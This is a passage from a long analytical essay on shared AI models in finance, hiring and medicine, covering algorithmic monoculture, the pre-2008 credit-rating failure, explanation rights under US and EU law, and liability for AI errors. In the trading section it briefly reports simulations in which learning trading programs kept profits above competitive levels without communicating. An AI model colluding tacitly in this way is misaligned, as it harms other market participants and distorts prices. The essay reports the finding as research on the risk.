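Independent errors also give borrowers who will not repay more chances to get a loan. If each lender mistakenly accepts 10 percent of these borrowers, one who applies to ten lenders has a 65 percent chance of getting a loan when the lenders' models are independent, compared with 10 percent when they share a model.

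### A more accurate algorithm that leads to worse decisions

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even if the algorithm is better than what it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms choose in random order, each hiring one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

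In an invented example, one of three candidates is much stronger than the other two, who are equally good. A firm's own evaluator ranks the strongest candidate first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and third 20 percent. The algorithm ranks her first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and third 15 percent. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | The other firm uses its own evaluator | The other firm uses the algorithm |
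|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm has a better chance of hiring her if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5 percent chance of hiring her, down from 44 percent. If the algorithm ranks her last, neither firm hires her, whereas with separate evaluators the second firm assesses her independently and often corrects the first firm's mistake.

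Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own evaluators but still creates this trap. A sufficiently accurate algorithm avoids it. In the example, the firms jointly do better using the algorithm once it ranks her first more than 76 percent of the time. The trap also does little harm in this example, lowering the chance that either firm hires her by three percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

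### Evidence from hiring

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring rather than lending. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and pymetrics reuses their results if they apply for another job within 330 days. For each job, it trains a model to recognise people who play like the employer's current staff.

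Among people who applied for four positions, the software recommended rejecting 10 percent for all four. The average rejection rate was 41.8 percent, so independent decisions would have produced roughly 3 percent. Among those who applied for ten, it recommended rejecting 4 percent for all ten, also more than chance would predict. The researchers then had the vendor run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But people who applied to a realistic selection of jobs would have to apply for 25 to bring their chance of failing every screening below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

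For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented CVs to 108 large US companies. The rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters had made the CVs about equally appealing, so there were no poor candidates for every company to reject. Real applicants differ in quality, so careful employers deciding independently would still often reject the same person.

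*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of AI models. Two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more often than a simple calculation that assumes independence predicts, even if neither influenced the other. The hiring data therefore show that rejections cluster, but not how many of the clustered rejections were mistakes. The hiring study did not test whether the games predict performance at work.

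### The case for a common model

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the danger of exclusion is overstated. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. In the example of the ten lenders, by contrast, independent models lead to more loans because each lender accepts everyone above a fixed score. This assumption suits lending better than hiring, since a bank can usually make one more good loan, while an employer with one vacancy cannot hire two people. It is still a simplification, because banks' money is also limited.

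They also suggest that bias may be easier to find and remove when all outcomes depend on one algorithm. The hiring study partly supports this. Because one vendor held everyone's records, the researchers could check thousands of decisions for racial disparities. Across all positions combined, the vendor's recommendations stayed within the US guideline on selection rates for different groups. The researchers had to examine positions separately to find that about 11 percent of those with enough data fell outside the guideline for Black applicants.

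A shared model can also be more accurate if it combines the information in the separate models. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan got the best results when all the firms used the average of their independent estimates. Separate models did almost as well, and a single ordinary model did worst. Hedden and Raghavan doubt, however, that pooling all that information would be practical for firms. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) also finds that more similar rankings make a market more efficient, but warns that the gap between groups can widen if the rankings agree more closely about one group than another.

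They are most persuaded by the objection that users of a shared model may stop learning. A bank can check its scores for people it refuses by buying data from a lender that accepts them. But if every lender uses the same model and cut-off, no lender has that data, and an error may never be discovered. In another of their simulations, people who shared all their information failed to identify the better of two options more often than people split into separate groups.

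A lender might be able to reduce this danger without losing accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research showing that many equally accurate models can exist for the same task and disagree about individuals. A lender could use a second, equally accurate model to reconsider people whom the common model refuses.

### Credit ratings before 2008

The best-documented case of shared reliance in finance involved credit ratings rather than AI. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors around the world relied on ratings from three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, when they bought American mortgage securities.

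A mortgage security pays investors out of the repayments on a pool of home loans. Banks divided these securities into slices, with the safest slice paid first. They then bundled risky slices from many pools into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations, and sliced those as well. The safety of the top slice depended on how likely the underlying loans were to default together.

Suppose a bundle contains five securities, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, and the top slice loses money only if at least three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is about 0.9 percent. If all five would fail together in a housing downturn, it is 10 percent. An investor who judged each security's risk correctly but wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the slice's risk by a factor of more than ten.

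Few investors examined this assumption, and they had little reason to under the rules. From 2002, a US bank needed only $1.60 of capital for every $100 of top-rated mortgage securities, compared with $4 for every $100 of ordinary home loans. Many funds could buy only highly rated bonds. Treasurers at different banks were all following the rules when they relied on ratings.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in January 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and that 83 percent of those given it in 2006 were later downgraded. Moody's had too little history of defaults to measure how likely mortgage securities were to fail together, and Gary Witt, a former manager there, told the commission that staff had made up the correlations. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle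 Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that "the converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

This was a structural failure. House prices could obviously fall across the country, and thousands of buyers could each have checked what the ratings assumed about such a fall, but most relied on the ratings instead. Downgrading one security did not correct the same assumption in the ratings of the others, and most treasurers in the same post would have bought similar bonds. Shared reliance spread an error that already existed. The commission also blamed the agencies' business model, in which the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. Many of the underlying loans were also bad.

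In 2010, section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and write their own standards of creditworthiness. National banks now have to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer can pay. Regulators replaced ratings mostly with formulas for calculating the capital that banks hold against mortgage securities. Many banks use the same formula, so an error in it could still affect them all, but anyone can read it and work out its assumptions.

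### Trading models that react alike

Shared reliance can also move prices. Suppose ten funds each use a model that sells a share once it has fallen by 5 percent. If one fund sells alone, its sale lowers the price by another percentage point, and the rule protects it from a bigger loss. If all ten sell together, the price falls by about 10 points more, and other investors may have to sell too. A fund that tested the rule on past prices could have found it safe, because the test left out the other nine funds' sales.

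Something similar happened in August 2007, before modern AI. The preprint *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) cites research which found that one or more large computer-driven funds had to sell shares quickly. The resulting price changes spread losses to other funds that held similar shares, although the funds had no formal connection.

The evidence on AI traders comes mostly from simulations. Aldridge and Krawciw describe work by Dou and colleagues in which trading programs that learn by trial and error kept their profits above competitive levels without communicating. The programs underused their private information, so prices became less informative. In Aldridge and Krawciw's own simulation, with two trading agents using similar strategies, the risk of a joint drawdown (a large loss for both at once) rose from 39.2 to 79.3 percent. Because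 all the data were synthetic, these figures show that crowding could be dangerous under the chosen assumptions, but not how often it happens in a real market.

In April 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a parliamentary committee that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that threatened the financial system (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank was working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI traders might herd, but her letter gave no results. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

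In June, Breeden warned of a scenario in which AI agents cause a "market meltdown" by all responding to the same signal in the same way, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that she also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything such agents do. If she is right, firms will need automatic limits like the one Knight Capital lacked, but those limits could themselves trigger simultaneous selling if every firm sets them at the same level.

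### The Warsaw halt of April 2025

People sometimes blame AI for market disruptions when the evidence is only about algorithms. On 7 April 2025, as share prices fell worldwide after new US tariffs, the Warsaw Stock Exchange stopped all trading from 3:15 to 4:15 p.m., according to WBJ's *WSE suspended trading for one hour do to volatility* (2025).

In a statement quoted in PAP's *WSE's decision to temporarily suspend trading*, the exchange said that the number of new and changed orders was more than 300 percent above average, "intensified by the activity of algorithmic trading strategies", and that earlier sessions had been more volatile. TVP World's *Warsaw bourse halted trading to prevent destabilization* reports that the exchange stopped trading to avoid reaching the stability limits of its trading system. The immediate problem was therefore the number of messages the exchange's computers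 had to handle.

That explanation does not require AI, because a simple program that cancels and replaces its orders whenever the price moves will also send a very large number of messages on a turbulent day. Some of the algorithms may have used machine learning, but the exchange did not say so. European rules require trading firms to flag which algorithm produced an order, so investigators could identify the busiest programs and ask their owners how they work. Until someone publishes such an analysis, the Warsaw case is evidence that automated trading can strain an exchange, but it is not evidence that AI models herded.

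### One vendor, many institutions

Institutions that depend on the same supplier can still make different kinds of decisions. According to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), specialised AI chips are the most concentrated part of the supply chain, a few companies dominate cloud computing, and the market for large AI models tends towards concentration. The board, which coordinates national financial authorities, also found that financial firms seemed to be using generative AI cautiously, with little use in critical operations.

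A 2024 working paper that the board cites found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors already relied on ChatGPT for its outages to affect trading. It does not show that ChatGPT made them trade in the same direction.

Using several copies of a model adds little independent judgement. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested ten copies of one language model in a simulated market where they bet on the answers to questions. The number of independent forecasters they are worth depends on the average correlation (ρ) between their errors:

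effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With ten agents and a correlation of 0.68, this comes to about 1.4. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time and a single agent 70.2 percent. The difference is within the margin of error, so the other nine agents did not measurably improve accuracy.

Buying from different vendors may do little to reduce the risk of shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. At a correlation of 0.78, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The true dependence between the models may be weaker than this suggests, because they had probably seen some answers in training and because a surprising event will mislead even forecasters who have nothing in common.

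A common supplier can also change many institutions' systems at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, including many at banks, hospitals and airlines. This was not a failure of an AI model, and the crashes were obvious within hours. A change to a model can be much harder to detect because the software keeps running. The first Epic Sepsis Model, for example, ran in hundreds of hospitals while missing most cases.

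### Who can see shared exposure

The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received replies from 28 authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Only a few collected data on whether AI was making markets move together. Fewer than half gathered information on AI annually, and none did so more often. The board said that direct indicators, such as measures of how AI models interact, were not available. It also said there was "still little empirical evidence" of AI-driven correlations affecting markets, but this is weak reassurance given how little monitoring takes place.

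The board suggests counting how many firms use each widely available model and keeping registers of critical AI services. Its decisions are not binding, so national authorities would have to do this. In the European Union, financial firms must already keep a register of their technology contracts for supervisors. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, which brings it under direct oversight by financial regulators. By April 2026 the Treasury had designated none, and the parliamentary committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

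A supplier register would show which banks depend on the same company, but not whether its model is making the same mistake at all of them. Suppose 40 banks use one vendor's model to assess loan applications, and each bank receives 50 applications a month from self-employed people. After an update, the approval rate for these applicants drops from 60 to 54 percent. A typical bank approves 27 of them instead of 30, and a fall of at least that size between two months would happen by chance about three times in ten. Across all 40 banks, approvals fall from 1,200 to 1,080, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000. The vendor might be able to see this if the banks share their results with it. A supervisor could see it only by collecting each bank's approval figures and the date it received the update.

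## Accountability: who must give reasons and who answers for harm

Suppose 40 banks use the same faulty model, and one of them wrongly refuses a self-employed woman. She could turn to the bank, the vendor or a regulator, and she may want reasons for the refusal, a reliable account of how it happened, or compensation. "Accountability" can mean any of these, but an organisation can provide one without the others.

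The bank that refused Daniel because of another man's missed payments sent him a notice citing missed payments and heavy card use. Those were its real reasons, so it had met its duty to give reasons. Suppose that two years later the credit agency separates the two men's files, and Daniel asks how the bank missed the mix-up. The log records that a credit officer clicked "confirm refusal" at 10:42 on 3 March, but not whether her screen warned her that two people shared the name or whether she opened the credit file. The vendor has since replaced the model and the agency has overwritten the old file, so the bank can't prove what she saw.

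To reconstruct the decision, the bank would have needed to keep the data as they arrived, the model's version number, its output, an image of the officer's screen and a record of what she opened or changed. Weightmans give hospitals similar advice about inquests, where a coroner may ask which product and version staff were using before a patient died, and how far it influenced them. If AI drafted the consultation notes, the hospital may also have to show what the clinician changed before approving them.

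Even a complete record might not get Daniel any money from the bank. If the bank acted reasonably on the agency's report, his better claim would be against the agency for merging the files.

Investigators may be able to reconstruct a wartime decision in detail even when no court will hear a claim about it. In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air defence system was automated but did not use modern AI. It recorded enough data for a Navy inquiry to compare what the computer showed with what the crew reported. The computer had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. Relatives sued the government and the companies that built Aegis, but a federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because US law bars suits over the military's combat activities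 in wartime. The United States later paid the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. Families of those killed at Minab would probably face the same obstacle in American courts, and they do not yet have a published inquiry.

### Reasons for a refused loan

In the United States, a lender's stated reasons for refusing credit must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary. The lender may write, for example, "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

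The duty therefore covers only the model's inputs, and lenders have some choice over which inputs to name. Suppose a lender awards points for three factors and accepts anyone who scores at least 60.

| | Payment history | Card use | Time in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 22 | 11 | 14 | 47 |
| Average for applicants just above the pass mark | 26 | 18 | 17 | 61 |
| Average for all applicants | 35 | 20 | 20 | 75 |

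The applicant falls furthest short on card use, by 7 points, when compared with people who barely passed, but on payment history, by 13 points, when compared with all applicants. The CFPB accepts either comparison. A lender that lists several reasons will probably mention both factors, but if it puts one first, she may get the wrong idea of what to improve.

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders they could not use an algorithm that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). The bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not rely on the reasons on its sample form if those were not the real ones. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the bureau's position as being that it should reissue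 even lawful guidance only if needed to reduce the burden of compliance.

The regulation still applies, and it contains no exception for complicated models. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) advised a bank that had refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident because it could not tell whether his income would continue. It said the bank should not give the reason as "insufficient income", since his current income was sufficient, or as "immigration status", if that was not the reason. A bank can ask a human underwriter which reason she meant, but someone has to work out the reason for a neural network's decision, and the official commentary offers little help. The commentary's guidance on credit scoring had not changed materially in more than 20 years, according to the law firm Skadden (2024).

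Liput (2026) claims in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the CFPB issued a new circular on complex algorithms in May 2026. Liput runs a company that sells risk management tools to lenders, and no known CFPB document or other report confirms the claim.

Another change has made the reasons less useful to some applicants. The CFPB had described these notices as a way to detect discrimination as well as to correct mistakes. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB's regulation has not recognised the "effects test" since July 2026. Under that test, a neutral-looking factor could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. An applicant who learns from a notice that such a factor counted against her may now have fewer ways to challenge it.

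Some states want to go further. Colorado's new rules let people ask for the personal data behind an adverse decision, correct errors and request a human review where this is commercially reasonable. A company that refuses a review must give specific evidence to support its refusal. These rights would help Daniel, whose problem was the data. The law takes effect in January 2027, but a federal court order restricts its enforcement for now, as National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) explains.

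### What European courts require

In Europe, applicants have had trouble establishing who must give them an explanation. After a lender refused a German applicant a loan, she asked the credit-scoring company SCHUFA how it had assessed her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not have those details.

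The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and gives people rights when companies make such decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself one of these decisions if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA's scores qualified because a score that was too low led to refusal "in almost all cases", in the court's words (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*).

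The test is how lenders use a score, whatever they call it. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, it is hard to argue that the score was only advice, whereas a bank that refuses 55 may be making the decision itself. An applicant cannot tell from her refusal letter which kind of bank she dealt with, so she or a regulator would need the bank's figures.

A dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract raised the question of how much a scoring company must explain. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that made her look very creditworthy and said it had weighted certain personal data equally. Either this was not the score behind the refusal, or the explanation left out something important.

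In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the claimant had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula, which few people could understand, nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. But a company must still explain the calculation, however complex it is. The court suggested it might be sufficient to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

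Daniel's bank could do this easily. Without the missed payments, his estimated chance of default would have been 6 percent instead of 18, and the bank would have lent to him. With the missed payments but little card use, the estimate would have been 10 percent, also below the 12 percent limit. He would learn that either change alone would have been enough, which he could not tell from an American notice listing both factors.

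Others can also check a statement like this by taking the same record, changing one entry and running the same version of the model again. This works even when nobody can follow the computation, although a language model that varies its answers would need many runs. It doesn't work if the bank has kept neither the model nor the record, so a company that cannot reconstruct its decisions will also struggle to prove that its reasons are true.

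Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company making this objection must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied such requests when they would reveal trade secrets. The person may never see the formula, but the authority or court can compare it with the company's explanation.

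These rights apply only when the decision is solely automated. European data protection authorities have warned companies that they cannot avoid these rights by adding token human involvement, but a person who asks for an explanation may have to prove that the involvement was token.

### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-assisted decisions that significantly affect them, even if a person had the final say. They can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain its main elements and the AI system's role. The right covers listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, health insurance pricing and emergency triage. It does not cover most diagnostic software, which is high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, not because its use is listed. A refused borrower will therefore have a right to an explanation that a misdiagnosed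 patient may lack. The Act does not cover military systems.

Article 14 requires makers to design a high-risk system so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This is better than requiring only a signature, since an insurer's doctor without the patient's file could sign but would lack the necessary support. But neither article specifies what share of errors the overseer must catch.

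Article 26 also requires organisations to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. People often discover harm later than that. A hospital that deleted its logs after seven months might meet the minimum and still be unable to answer a patient whose missed tumour was discovered the following year.

The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation also depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so few people are likely to benefit from it before then.

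### Is anyone responsible?

All these rules assume that somebody is responsible for what an AI system does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning after its release may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its operators could have predicted. Matthias argued that if it then harms someone, it would be unfair to blame them.

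An obvious reply is that someone always chose to deploy the machine. A person who releases a dog into a playground is still to blame if it bites a child, even if nobody could have predicted which child. This reply fits most of the failures described so far. Cigna's list of codes did not update itself after its release, and the people who introduced it could foresee wrong denials, even though they could not name the patients.

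The reply is weaker when several people share the choice. Suppose a vendor tests a sepsis alarm on patients at three hospitals, a fourth hospital's purchasing committee reads the results, and its IT department switches the alarm on. Each assumes that one of the others will test the alarm on local patients, so the hospital ends up running an alarm that nobody has tested on them, though nobody chose this. The hospital's board should have given someone the job of testing it, but failing to do so is different from knowingly accepting the risk.

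*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) separates four kinds of responsibility: being to blame for harm, being able to explain one's own conduct to others, having public officials answer to citizens, and taking steps to prevent harm. It argues that AI can open a gap in any of these, even when the system does not learn. The doctor who sent Ana home may be blameless and still unable to explain to her why she got no nurse's visit. Nobody had the job of asking patients about other hospitals, which is a gap in prevention, and finding someone to blame afterwards would fill neither that gap nor the gap in explanation.

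This account makes Matthias's problem look less mysterious. A hospital can assign the job of asking patients about other admissions and keep records that let a doctor explain a score. A real gap in blame may remain in rare cases where nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm, but people already accept that some accidents are no one's fault, and compensation does not have to depend on blame.

### The moral crumple zone

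Organisations often find someone to blame too easily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame even though that person had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve, whether or not the valve closed. The valve stuck open, but the operators believed it had shut, and many accounts of the accident blamed them.

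The NHS representative blamed human error for the false diabetes record in London, which was accurate but incomplete. His explanation focused attention on the summariser, who had noticed the mistake, rather than on the AI tool and the process for filing its drafts.

Some people who are blamed for a failure did have control over it, so they are not crumple zones. One example is a radiologist who has enough time but signs a report without opening the scan. An investigator can distinguish these cases by asking what the person could have known and done at the time. If the person had the file, the time and the authority to refuse, it is fair to ask why they didn't use them. If any of these was missing, the investigator should ask who left the person without it.

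### Who pays when a patient is harmed

In June 2026 the UK's Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors accused of malpractice, warned that doctors could be held liable for AI errors, Arab48 reported. The society's examples were software that misses a lung tumour on an X-ray and software that wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, causing a severe bleed. The society says a doctor could bear full responsibility for such harm under current law, and wants AI to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 so that developers share the liability.

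A doctor's control over the outcome differs between these examples. She can check a recommended warfarin dose against the patient's latest clotting test, so it is often reasonable to expect her to catch the error. If she was supposed to read the X-ray herself, she may have been negligent in missing the tumour. But if the hospital had told her to read only the images that the software flagged, she never had a chance to find it, and the hospital should answer for that arrangement.

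NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has since issued guidance. According to Weightmans, it reminds NHS organisations that the ordinary rules of negligence still apply, that providers and clinicians remain responsible for safe care, and that a manufacturer may be responsible for a defective product. This does not resolve the society's complaint. A patient suing in negligence must show that someone fell short of a reasonable standard, and a doctor's conduct is much easier to examine than a vendor's code.

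State-backed schemes, rather than individual doctors, usually pay compensation when NHS treatment causes harm, though employers and professional regulators may still investigate the doctors involved. In private practice, doctors depend on their own indemnity cover.

Fear of liability may also influence how doctors use AI. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if AI had flagged it than if no AI had been involved. A doctor who expects this will be reluctant to overrule the software, even when she has good grounds. By using the AI, her hospital would then discourage the independent opinion it pays her to give.

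The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Courts can also order manufacturers to disclose evidence. A manufacturer can be liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

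The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial loss, so it could help a patient harmed by a faulty dose recommendation but not Daniel. It also applies only to defective products, so it may not help when software works as described and a hospital uses it for the wrong purpose. The European Commission has abandoned a companion proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

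Contracts can move much of the cost back to the customer. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda described how American vendors of health record systems used "hold harmless" clauses to shift liability to hospitals and clinicians, even those that had followed the vendor's instructions. Under the new directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to avoid its liability to an injured person, but it may still be able to negotiate with a hospital over which of them bears the cost.

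Some division of responsibility between vendors and users is reasonable. Palantir's position on Minab, that it was not responsible for the underlying data, is defensible if the government controlled those data. The arrangement leaves a gap only if neither side checks the data, or if the users think the vendor does. A hospital or bank can reduce this risk by listing the checks it depends on and getting the vendor to confirm in writing which ones it performs.

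### The burden of proof

Requiring human review may do harm as well as good if reviewers miss many errors and take the blame for them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) makes this argument after examining 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others required that officials be able to override the output, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that people were generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expected.

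He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. An agency that would have trouble defending an inaccurate algorithm can do so by promising that an official will check every output. The promise reassures the public and makes the official answerable for errors she probably won't catch.

The batch denials at Cigna, a private insurer, would have been harder to defend without a doctor's signature. But human review is sometimes more than a formality. In Medicare's pilot in Texas, physicians approved more than half of the requests that the first stage had not approved. Abolishing the requirement for physician review there would have left more patients without care that met Medicare's criteria.

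Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that there is evidence the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject their case. The institution, rather than the employee on duty when the tool fails, would bear the burden of proof.

For the bank that uses AI to draft loan memos, this would mean first testing whether its credit officers catch planted errors. If they missed many, the bank could not simply cite their approval as a safeguard. It would have to justify the number of flawed memos getting through, or reduce it. The OCC's framework points in this direction but does not bind banks.

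Institutions can also produce poor evidence. JPMorgan's reviewers documented a model's weaknesses and approved it anyway, and a hospital under pressure to save money could do the same. Green relies on public review to prevent this, which suits a welfare agency better than a private insurer or a military command with secret targets. The insurer and the command would need an inspector or court with access to their records.

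If a tool does find more cancers, delay also harms patients, who go without that benefit while a hospital gathers evidence about its staff. The Swedish mammography trial shows that a large programme can collect that evidence while using the tool, but a small clinic could not run such a trial. It might instead start with low-risk cases, or share a test with other clinics that have similar staff and equipment.

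Putting the burden on institutions would also make it fairer to blame individuals. If a hospital has shown that its radiologists have the scans, the time and the authority to disagree with the software, and that most of them catch its mistakes, a radiologist who signs off without looking at the scans has no good excuse.
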